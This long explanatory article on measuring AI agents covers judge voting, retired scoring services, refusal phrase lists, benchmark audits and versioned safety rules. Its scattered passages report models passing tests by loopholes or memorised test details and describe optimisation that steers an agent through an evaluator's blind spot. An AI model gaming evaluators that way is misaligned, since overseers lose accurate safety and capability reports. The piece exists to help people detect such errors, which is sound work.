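| A quarter of the records have a 40% chance, the rest have none | 10% | 7.9% |
| The judge is wrong every time on a tenth of the records | 10% | 10% |

Voting can also make verdicts less accurate. If the judge gets a record wrong in 60 per cent of runs, a majority vote over five runs gets it wrong 68 per cent of the time. With more votes, the majority converges on the judge's most frequent verdict for that record, even if that verdict is wrong.

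Voting also doesn't make close calls repeatable. If single runs split 60 to 40, two runs disagree 48 per cent of the time, and two five-run votes still disagree 43 per cent of the time. When a single run errs 10 per cent of the time, five-run votes reduce disagreement from 18 to 1.7 per cent, so voting mostly helps where the verdict was already fairly stable.

The retailer should store all five answers, because a three-to-two vote gives the same verdict as a five-to-nothing vote but marks a record that a person might want to read. It should also check that the service hasn't returned one saved answer five times. Using different models as voters makes them less likely to all make the same mistake, though *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in fields such as finance.

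### When the supplier changes or withdraws the judge

A hosted judge is available only as long as its supplier offers it. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform retired the older one during the study. Contracts usually allow this. Google Cloud's policy for its Vertex AI platform is to keep a deprecated product available for a period set in the terms of service, after which the company can shut it down.

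The best-documented case is Perspective API, which uses a simpler kind of model. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has scored short texts for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. In 61 of them it helped to evaluate language models, and in 29 it filtered their training text.

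Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without numbering its versions. It had good reason to, because slurs and coded insults change, but scores already published still came from older versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 prompts that researchers use to test whether a language model produces toxic text. The collection's creators had scored the prompts before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, about 10,000 had gone from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had gone the other way. They report a 49 per cent fall in toxic prompts, although their published counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46 per cent.

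The change also altered comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark run at Stanford, had ranked 37 language models by how often their output was toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same outputs again in April 2023, when HELM had been active for about six months. The scores of 13 models changed, which moved 24 models to a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place. The headline measure for a method of reducing toxicity that had appeared only a few months earlier fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. A developer who scored a new model in 2023 and compared it with older published figures could have reported an improvement that came from the change in the scorer.

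Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the larger shifts, and Jigsaw had said it could not notify users of every update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the scored texts with the date of scoring, and suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The retailer could likewise rescore the same few hundred files each week. If more labels change than expected from the measured flip rate, the service has probably changed.

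To check whether a provider still runs the model it claims to, Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes replaying recorded requests and looking for answers that differ too much from the originals. If 300 replays all pass, then at 95 per cent confidence a substitute model would fail the check on less than about 1 per cent of requests, by the same arithmetic as for re-running an evaluator. But in Zhou's tests of nine models from seven providers, reproducibility differed 5.8-fold between models. The check has to tolerate bigger differences for the less reproducible ones, so it could miss a substitute.

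According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to verify an old score or produce a new one. Researchers can still look up the scores that Hartmann and colleagues have published for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections, but their archive, like any store of verdicts, has no score for a sentence that isn't in it.

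Switching judges also changes the results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changed between refusing and complying when the random seed and temperature changed. It found inconsistent responses to 32 per cent of the requests with a Llama model as judge and 27.3 per cent with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A team that has to replace its judge should therefore run the old and new judges on the same records while the old one still works.

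### Is a frozen local classifier a pure function?

A classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a few categories, such as "customer data" or "other", and it can be much smaller than a general language model. If the retailer downloads one and never retrains it, nobody else can change or withdraw it. In mathematical terms it is certainly a function:

label = f(file, weights)

Whether the program that computes it is also a pure function depends on how the retailer runs the program. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested small models that choose between given answers. For one with 0.8 billion weights, changing the batch from 64 items to 16 altered up to 3 per cent of its choices, although the weights and random seed stayed the same. Some other set-ups in the study gave results identical to the last bit. The output of a frozen model in the retailer's own building can therefore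 still depend on which other files it processes at the same time.

A frozen classifier counts as a pure function if the retailer meets these conditions:

- The calling program loads the weights, checks their hash and passes them in.
- The classifier takes the highest score and uses no random sampling.
- It processes one file at a time or uses batch-invariant software.
- The software versions and the type of processor never change.

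The last condition is the hardest to keep, and it weakens one of the main advantages of a pure evaluator. The company that supplied the agent can run the classifier on its own machine, but a few borderline files may get different verdicts on a different GPU. The simplest classifiers, which only add up a weight for each word, can avoid this by storing the weights as whole numbers, as the retailer stores money in pence. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result on any machine. A neural network has other steps that are harder to convert to whole-number arithmetic.

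The retailer can also have the classifier return "unknown" when the scores for the two labels are closer than a set margin, and the evaluator may then return "cannot judge". For a file near the edge of the margin, a small numerical difference could still change "violation" to "cannot judge", but that is less serious than changing it to "no violation".

A perfectly repeatable classifier is still not a fixed rule, because nobody can state the condition that a file has to meet. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* shows how arbitrary that condition can be. For its least stable models, reordering the answer options changed between 38 and 73 per cent of the choices. A program that always lists the options in one order will hide this effect, because it will get the same answer every time and show a flip rate of zero.

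## Measuring what fixed rules miss and what they wrongly flag

Rerunning an evaluator on the same records cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. To find such mistakes, someone has to independently judge a sample of the records, including some that the evaluator passed.

### A reported rate can be right by accident

Suppose the retailer's agent breaks the customer-data rule in 2 per cent of its runs. The evaluator catches 70 per cent of these violations, perhaps because it checks emails but not uploads, and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of acceptable runs. These rates give the following counts over 100,000 runs.

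| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable runs | 490 | 97,510 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The evaluator misses 30 per cent of violations, and 26 per cent of its flags are false alarms. It still reports a violation rate of 1.89 per cent, close to the true rate of 2 per cent, because its 490 false alarms offset most of the 600 violations it misses. The errors would not offset each other as closely at other true rates. If the agent broke the rule in 10 per cent of its runs, the same evaluator would report 7.45 per cent, and if the agent never broke it, 0.5 per cent.

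Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent matters because acceptable runs outnumber violations by 49 to 1. The rarer the violation, the lower the false-alarm rate must be for the flags to be worth a privacy officer's time.

### Sampling flagged and passed runs

The retailer can count only the bottom row of that table. It can estimate the other rows in four steps:

1. Draw one random sample from the flagged runs and another from the passed runs.
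2. Mix the two samples and hide the evaluator's verdicts, so that they can't sway the reviewers.
3. Have two people label each run separately under the written rule, with a third to settle disagreements.
4. Scale the result for each sample up to the group it came from, and give an interval.

Suppose the reviewers label 200 flagged runs and 3,000 passed runs. They confirm 148 of the flags, or 74 per cent (95 per cent interval 68 to 80). Among the passed runs they find 18 violations, or 0.6 per cent (0.38 to 0.95). Scaled up to all runs, that makes about 1,400 violations caught and 590 missed, so the evaluator catches about 70 per cent. This estimate is imprecise because the number missed could be from about 370 to 930. Even if the count of 1,400 were exact, the share caught could lie between 60 and 79 per cent.

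The second sample has to be large because only about one passed run in 160 is a violation. A team that labelled 300 passed runs would have a 16 per cent chance of finding no violations, and might then conclude that the evaluator misses nothing.

The retailer can reduce the labeling work by sampling unevenly. It might label one in ten of the passed runs in which any data left the company and one in a hundred of the rest, then count each violation as ten in the first group and as a hundred in the second. If data left the company in 5,000 of the passed runs, this takes about 1,400 labels instead of 3,000. The retailer shouldn't skip the second group, because the evaluator's worst gaps may be routes that nobody has thought of.

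Reviewers need at least as much evidence as the evaluator had, and preferably more. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes an audit in which two language models looked for recorded runs that had been wrongly failed, first with screenshots and then without them. Without screenshots, the number of wrong fails found by one model fell from 14 to 8, and the number found by the other fell from 10 to 6. Reviewers who see only the evaluator's record will likewise miss errors that the record doesn't reveal, so the retailer should also give them the mail server's logs and the files themselves.

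The estimated share of wrong verdicts also depends on who reviews them. In the same audit, two models and two groups of people judged the same 104 runs, which were chosen to include every run on which the models disagreed. Their estimates ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent.

Some of this spread may disappear if reviewers know exactly which question they are answering. For the booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by using a loophole, a reviewer could give different answers to "Did the agent serve the customer?" and "Did it keep to the policy?"

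### Correcting the reported rate

Once the retailer knows its evaluator's error rates, it can correct the violation rate that the evaluator reports. Let p be the true violation rate and q the reported one. Let se (sensitivity) be the share of violations that the evaluator flags, and sp (specificity) the share of acceptable runs that it passes. Flags come from caught violations and from false alarms, so

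q = p × se + (1 − p) × (1 − sp)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

q = p × (se + sp − 1) + (1 − sp)

and therefore

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. For the retailer, it gives (0.0189 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0139 / 0.695 = 0.02, the true rate.

In the month of the audit, the two samples already provide an estimate of all violations, caught and missed, so the retailer doesn't need the formula. The formula is useful in later months, when there are new verdicts but no new labels. It relies on the old error rates, which may no longer hold. Suppose the next version of the agent sends more of its files through a shared folder that the evaluator doesn't check. The evaluator now catches 35 per cent of violations instead of 70, while the true violation rate stays at 2 per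 cent. It reports a rate of 1.19 per cent, and the formula with the old error rates gives 0.99 per cent. The retailer would conclude that violations had halved, although the agent broke the rule as often as before. The retailer therefore needs fresh labels whenever the agent, its tasks or the evaluator changes.

When violations are rare, the estimated true rate is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent instead of 0.5, the same reported 1.89 per cent would mean a true rate of 1.29 per cent. Sampling the flagged runs separately gives a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. The 200 labels on flagged runs put it between about 0.39 and 0.63 per cent, whereas 200 acceptable runs chosen at random would probably contain one false alarm or none.

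The formula can also return an impossible answer. If the evaluator flags 0.4 per cent of runs one month, the corrected rate is −0.14 per cent. Either the number of false alarms was low by chance or the false-alarm rate has changed. If se and sp add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. This happens, for example, when an evaluator flags a tenth of the violations and a tenth of the acceptable runs. It flags 10 per cent of runs whatever the agent does, so its results give no information about the true violation rate. When the sum is only a little above 1, small errors in se or sp produce large errors in p.

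Even when the formula works, it corrects only the rate. The 490 acceptable runs still have a "violation" verdict, and the retailer still doesn't know which 600 of the passed runs broke the rule.

### Wrong fails in tests of agents

Most published measurements of rule errors come from tests of ability, in which "fail" means the agent didn't complete its task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 runs that five public tests had scored as failures and found 15.3 per cent of the verdicts wrong (95 per cent interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 10.7 per cent of the runs the agent had succeeded, and in another 4.7 per cent the task was impossible or something in the test environment blocked it.

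| Test | What the evaluator checks | Failures audited | Wrong fails | Broken tasks | Verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Fields in business records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
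| AssistantBench | Answer from the open web against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one run wrongly marked as a failure, a WebArena agent had correctly listed five books that forum users recommended. The broken tasks included an AssistantBench search that ran into a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out) and an OSWorld question about the battery level of a machine without a battery.

WorkArena's lack of errors in 24 runs is expected from checks on named fields, where a correct outcome can take only one form. But with so few runs, its true share of wrong verdicts could still be as high as about 12 per cent, and WebArena's, with five in 23, could be anywhere from about 10 to 42 per cent. The audit is good evidence that wrong fails are common, but weak evidence about which test has the most. The exact answer formats in WebArena Verified are meant to reduce wrong fails in WebArena.

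The audit included only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of how many runs passed when they should have failed. Similarly, a safety team that reviewed only its flags would learn about false alarms but not about missed violations.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, also reviewed only failures, but reviewed all of them. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks under four settings, for a total of 660 runs. The evaluator accepted 192 runs and rejected 468, but human reviewers found that 47 of the rejected runs had succeeded. Typical causes were a correct answer in an unexpected format, a change to the website that the final check missed, and a valid result followed by a badly formed stop command. The 47 runs are 10 per cent of the recorded failures but 20 per cent of the 239 successes, and the second figure is the measure of how much ability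 the evaluator overlooked.

The errors also distorted comparisons between settings. With one version of the agent, the evaluator accepted 49 runs when the agent could take 15 steps and only 43 when it could take 25, which made the extra steps look harmful. After review, the counts were 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting and warn against comparing the two step limits directly, but most of the apparent drop came from the evaluator. They also cite AgentRewardBench, a 2025 study that used expert reviews of web agents' runs and found that rule-based evaluators can underreport success. Replacing the rules with a model judge was not a simple fix in that study, because none of the twelve judges tested excelled on every benchmark.

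### Software tests that check the wrong thing

Similar faults occur when software tests do the grading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose these 138 because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of the audited problems.

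In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too broad and checked for features that the description did not specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three.

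These 138 problems were the hardest for o3, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

Faulty tests had also changed what the score measured. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A model with the same programming skill that hadn't memorized those notes would probably have failed.

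OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then reviewed these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

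This second audit also looked for wrong passes, and found that some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents found it in only 4.1 per cent. By then, the best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task must have earned at least ten points of that score on broken ones. Some of those points may have come from incomplete solutions, and others from guessing or remembering what the tests required.

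A team can spot some of these faults without a full audit. If a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard. A safety rule that flags every run, or has never flagged any, is similarly suspect.

### Perfect scores on planted faults

A team may prefer to plant violations in artificial records, because it then knows the right verdicts without asking anyone. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested rule-based detectors this way on 30 artificial agent runs with 48 planted faults. The detectors found all 48 and raised no false alarms on the clean runs.

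Perfect scores are unsurprising here, because the people who plant the faults usually have the same idea of a fault as the people who write the rules. Pakhomov and Nijkamp claim only that their result shows the implementation is consistent. On real work, one of the thresholds, meant to catch an agent that makes too many tool calls, also flagged runs where heavy tool use was justified. If the retailer planted 50 emails with expired approvals, its evaluator would probably catch every one, but the test would show nothing about uploads unless somebody thought to plant one.

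### Phrase lists and refusals

Many safety tests send a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. The simplest way to recognise a refusal is to search the answer for a stock phrase. One widely used list, from the HarmBench test, has 31 entries, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI".

A fixed list of refusal phrases flags some responses that aren't refusals and misses some that are. "I cannot stress enough how slowly you should heat it" contains the listed phrase "I cannot" but gives instructions. "That is a conversation to have with your doctor" declines to help without using any listed phrase.

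*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks, checked the HarmBench list against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. It also checked a small model that an earlier project, SORRY-Bench, had trained to recognise refusals. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Phrase list | SORRY-Bench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals recognised, out of 94 | 53 | 87 |
| Other answers mistaken for refusals, out of 106 | 4 | 13 |
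| Agreement with the human consensus | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Refusal rate reported (human labels: 47%) | 28.5% | 50% |

Answers that contain a listed phrase are usually refusals, more often than answers the trained judge labels as refusals. But the list missed 41 refusals that contained no listed phrase, mostly indirect ones, which made the models look much more willing to help with harmful requests than they were.

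Error rates measured on a mixture of models may be badly wrong for any one of them, because each model has its own way of declining. With se = 0.564 and sp = 0.962, the correction formula turns the reported 28.5 per cent back into 47. But suppose a new model also refuses 47 per cent of the time and always begins its refusals with "I cannot". The list catches every refusal and reports about 49 per cent, which the formula changes to 86.

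The gap between phrase lists and trained judges also depends on the material being judged. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both on answers to XSTest, an older test built around harmless questions that sound dangerous. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0 per cent of these answers, and WildGuard, a trained safety classifier, on 96.3 per cent. The human annotators agreed with one another on 89.7 to 95.3 per cent.

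Phrase lists work best when a refusal can take only a few forms. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied questions that have no answer, and its first version detected refusals by words such as "undefined" and "no solution". A review of 4,500 outputs, in which a model proposed the labels and an author checked the uncertain cases, found four false positives. The study later switched to a model-assisted method for its main results. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, suggests tailoring the phrases to the application. The retailer could go further by requiring its agent to decline with one fixed sentence or a "declined" code, which a fixed rule can detect exactly.

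### Partial refusals

People disagree most about answers that are neither a clear refusal nor clear help. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sorted answers with a keyword filter followed by a language model. The resulting labels matched those of its two annotators about 92 per cent of the time overall, with 97 per cent agreement on refusals, 79 per cent on compliance and only 49 per cent on partial refusals. Since 86 per cent of the answers were refusals, a program that labelled every answer a refusal would have scored 86 per cent. An evaluator can therefore have high overall accuracy and still fail on the cases that matter, so a report should give the error rate for each kind of answer.

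Written rules can settle some borderline cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave its model judge a document with six such rulings. An answer that talks around the subject without giving any content counts as a refusal. So does one that discusses a harmful request but leaves out the details that would make it usable. A request for clarification counts as ambiguous. Another study could reasonably rule differently on the second case, and the two studies would then report different refusal rates for the same answers.

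Model judges can label refusals accurately when the definitions are clear. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched the agreed human label on 95 of 100 answers, though the interval around that rate runs from about 89 to 98 per cent. When deciding whether a refusal was implicit, it made one error in 77.

Smaller samples leave more doubt. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) checked a panel of three automatic judges on 50 answers and found 90 per cent agreement with the human majority, with an interval of 78.6 to 95.7 per cent. In all five errors, the panel called an answer a refusal and the annotators decided two to one that it wasn't. The panel therefore counted 25 refusals, while the human majority counted 20.

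### Harmful content

Counting refusals is a poor way to detect harm, even with a perfect refusal detector. A model may agree to a dangerous request but give instructions that don't work, or apologise and then give instructions that do. Searching for dangerous words is no better, because "Never mix bleach with ammonia" contains the same keywords as advice to mix them, and a harmful answer can avoid both words by referring to "the first bottle" and "the second bottle".

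The meaning of an agent's action can be just as hard to read from its form. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, note that a tool call which transmits a secret value may be a necessary login or an unauthorised disclosure. They tested five model judges on 5,219 agent runs from four collections. On one of these, R-Judge, fixed rules did clearly worse than the model judge GLM-5.2. The general rules of Kekatos and colleagues had flagged fewer than a quarter of the unsafe records, while GLM-5.2 caught 88.2 per cent, and 99.2 per cent of its flags were correct.

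### Mistakes that model judges repeat

However, all five judges caught a smaller share of the violations on two of the other three collections than on R-Judge. This table gives each judge's average over all four collections.

| Judge | Violations caught | Flags that were correct | Runs with a usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.2% | 77.1% | 95.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 91.9% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | 51.6% | 99.9% |
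| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.4% | 93.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 37.2% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

JEV picks from fixed answers and gives probabilities, while the other four also write explanations. The first two columns count only runs for which the judge returned a usable verdict, which can make a judge look better than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 98.7 per cent accurate on one collection of 500 runs, but that figure covers only the 151 runs for which it returned a usable verdict.

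MCPHunt, which follows sensitive data as an agent moves it between services, is the collection closest to the customer-data rule. GLM-5.2 caught 31.2 per cent of its violations, and the best of the five judges caught 69.1 per cent, but almost half of that judge's flags were false. Wang and Gao had revised MCPHunt's labels themselves and recommend that future studies use independently reviewed ones, so these figures are less certain than the size of the collection suggests. MCPHunt also plants recognisable strings in the data to show where it goes. Code can look for an exact string without judgment, but deciding whether the agent was allowed to send the data there requires either a model or a recorded approval.

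The share of flags that are correct in such a study depends on how common violations are, so it won't carry over to a team whose runs contain fewer of them. About 22 per cent of MCPHunt's runs are violations. Four in five of GLM-5.2's flags on those runs were correct, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the acceptable ones. Only 2 per cent of the retailer's runs are violations, so with the same error rates GLM-5.2 would raise about three false alarms there for every correct flag.

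Model judges make some errors because of superficial features of the text. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) altered answers in ways that should make no difference to a safety judge, and found that the judges were not robust to these changes. In separate tests, they put an apology in front of an answer, added a made-up authoritative source, or reworded the answer at greater length with the same meaning. They expected these features to mislead judges because safe answers often contain them. Models tend to apologise when they refuse, and answers that avoid misinformation often cite sources.

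A judge may rate apologetic answers higher on every run, so a low flip rate doesn't rule out this bias and a majority vote doesn't remove it. The bias can affect results even when nobody is trying to manipulate the judge, because one model may apologise more than another.

The retailer can run the same test on any evaluator without knowing which verdicts are correct. It adds an apology to a few hundred records and counts how many verdicts change. A phrase list does badly because it counts any answer containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal. The customer-data evaluator's verdicts don't change, because none of its conditions depends on what the agent writes about itself. But the model that labels the files might change its labels if the apology were inside a file.

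## Updating the rules, and what happens when systems are optimised against them

If a rule never changes, this year's scores remain comparable with last year's, but over time the rule covers less of what the agent does. Updating the rule restores coverage but makes the scores harder to compare, because a change in score may come from the agent or from the new rule. With a deterministic evaluator, a team can largely avoid this choice by keeping the old version and running both versions on the same records. This works only if the old records contain the facts that the new rule needs.

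### A new tool that the rule does not cover

Suppose that on 1 April the retailer gives its agent a file-sharing tool, which turns a file into a link that other people can open. Version 3 of the customer-data rule lists only the email tool under `sending_tools`, so the evaluator skips every shared link. It would return "no violation" even if the agent shared the whole customer database this way.

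Adding the tool to the list isn't enough. The agent might create a link on Monday that nobody outside opens until Thursday, and an approval could expire in between. Whether the file has left the company depends on who can open the link, which the email rule never had to check. Approvals also name a recipient, so they don't fit a link that anyone can open. The policy's owner decides that creating the link counts as sending, and that a link open to outsiders needs an approval that expressly allows sharing by link.

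The retailer can then introduce version 4 in five steps:

1. Give the new version a number that covers the code, the rules and the libraries together, and store it with every verdict.
2. Keep version 3 runnable, and check now and then that it still gives its stored verdicts on old records.
3. Run both versions on every stored record.
4. Publish both totals and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.
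5. Sort the changed verdicts by cause and read a sample from each group.

The fourth step covers changes in both directions because they can cancel out in the total. If a new version finds 40 more violations and drops 40 false alarms, 80 verdicts change but the total stays the same. Sorting the changed verdicts by cause is easier if each version makes only one change to the rule. A changed verdict that nobody can explain probably comes from a fault in the new code.

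These steps are much harder with a model judge, because a few dozen real changes would be hard to find among its ordinary flips.

Changes should also take effect only between runs, as in the process that Mandl and colleagues propose, where the agent can't edit the acceptance conditions. In their example, a coding agent adds a check on bank account numbers, but the requirement doesn't specify whether lower-case letters are acceptable, so two programs that differ on this point both pass. If the difference matters, the team refines the requirement and adds a condition for later runs.

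### Old records that lack the new field

The retailer's recorder logged every call to the sharing tool from the start, but it began storing who could open each link only on 1 June. Re-scoring 10,000 runs from each month gives these results.

| Month | Violations, version 3 | Violations, version 4 | Cannot judge, version 4 | Violation rate, version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 120 | 120 | 20 | 1.2 to 1.4% |
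| May | 90 | 90 | 60 | 0.9 to 1.5% |
| June | 60 | 135 | 0 | 1.35% |

Violations halved between April and June under version 3, but under version 4 the data show neither a rise nor a fall, because June's rate is within April's range. The agent had switched from email to links, which accounted for 75 of its violations in June.

Counting "cannot judge" as "no violation" would give a violation rate of 0.9 per cent for May and 1.35 per cent for June, a 50 per cent increase caused by better recording. Under version 4, the rate should be reported as a single figure only from June, with ranges for April and May.

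The retailer may be able to narrow those ranges if the file-sharing service keeps a history of each link's settings. The retailer can then add to the record the setting that applied at the time of sharing, marked with its source and the date of the addition. It can't use the link's current setting, which may have changed since, without repeating the naive check's mistake of judging a past act by present facts.

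Some evaluation software already separates scoring a model from running it. *Scoring Workflow*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its Inspect toolkit, describes how to run a model without scoring it and score the stored log later. Scoring a stored log avoids rerunning the model, which is the slow and expensive part, so it also suits people who are still developing the scorer. But the institute's *inspect score* warns users to re-score only logs they trust, because the command runs code that the log names and uses the model settings stored in it. A retailer that accepts records from suppliers should treat those records purely as data and choose the evaluator itself.

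### When the tasks change too

Re-scoring old records is not enough when a new version adds tasks, because no records exist for those tasks. METR (2026) faced this problem in January, when it released version 1.1 of its time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. METR removed or modified tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or a model could easily get the points without doing the work.

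METR had to run the models again, and did so for only 14 of the 33 with old estimates. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, some would have needed different software to call tools, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

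In the old version, a November 2023 edition of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a 16-fold rise. In the new version, the figures are 3.6 and 214 minutes, a 59-fold rise. Comparing the old figure for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 would give a 25-fold rise, which matches neither version.

METR had also changed its evaluation software, so it tried to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks using both the old and new software, and two of them scored significantly higher with the old software. Three models run on the new tasks scored almost the same with both. METR concludes that the change in tasks and random variation explain most of the difference, and that the software explains a relatively small share.

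METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks these results, offers both versions and a dated list of updates, including a March 2026 correction of a calculation error. However, a figure given without a version number can easily stay in use after that version is replaced. The page's explanatory notes, for example, give GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is close to the old 138 minutes and well below the new 214.

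By May, the page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with version 1.1's tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

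### What to publish with a result

A result needs enough detail for others to repeat the scoring and interpret the score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, treats these needs separately. Its reproducibility signal covers the few fields needed to rerun an evaluation. Its completeness signal also covers the benchmark's goals, the definition of what it measures, the scoring instructions, the intended uses and the known limitations. A result can include every field needed for a rerun and still leave readers unsure what the score means. The format shows which fields are missing but gives no grade.

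For June, the retailer might publish this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Customer-data check, version 4, with hashes of the code, rules and libraries |
| Records | 10,000 runs from June, with one hash for the whole set |
| Agent | Model, provider, version and settings |
| Verdicts | 135 violations, none that the evaluator could not judge |
| Previous version | 60 violations; 75 verdicts changed to "violation", all because of shared links; none changed the other way |
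| Scope | Files sent by email or link; does not cover customer data typed into a message |
| Errors | Missed violations and false alarms in the latest labelled sample, with its date |
| Use in tuning | Whether anyone chose the agent's model or instructions by this score |

The first three rows let the company that supplied the agent repeat the scoring, if it has the records. The other rows help a reader decide how far to trust the result.

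If a model labelled the files, the retailer should describe that step too. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) argues that work on the weaknesses of model judges has mostly produced technical fixes, while the field still lacks standard, transparent and reproducible practice. The paper proposes a card for designing and reporting such judgments.

An evaluator's error rates can change completely once somebody uses its scores to improve the agent, which is why the table includes the last row.

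### How optimisation finds the gap

Suppose the retailer's team had been rewriting the agent's instructions since April, keeping whichever wording produced the fewest violations under version 3. They would have kept a wording that happened to make the agent prefer links over email. Selecting by score would have been enough to cause this, even if the team didn't know about the gap and neither the agent nor the program that wrote the instructions had access to the rule.

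Training with a reward from a fixed rule works similarly, but it adjusts the model's weights instead of its instructions. Both methods select for whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose.

A gap that ordinary use almost never reaches can become likely to matter. Suppose one new wording in a thousand leads the agent through it. A team that writes a single wording has a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting the gap. After 50 wordings the chance is about 5 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 95 per cent:

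1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The team also keeps the wording that exploits the gap in the evaluator, because it scores best. The evaluator's error rate measured on an ordinary agent is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on an agent optimised against it.

A deterministic evaluator is slightly easier to optimise against than a model judge that errs at random, because a trick that works once on a record will always work on that record, while a lucky score from the judge may not recur. But model judges also have consistent biases, and a search can exploit those just as well.

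### Wahi's account of a judge under optimisation

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this happening in working systems. Wahi, an AI research engineer, spent several months running programs that automatically rewrote prompts for reviewing contracts, checking legal compliance and rating code. Wahi lists eleven ways the scoring failed.

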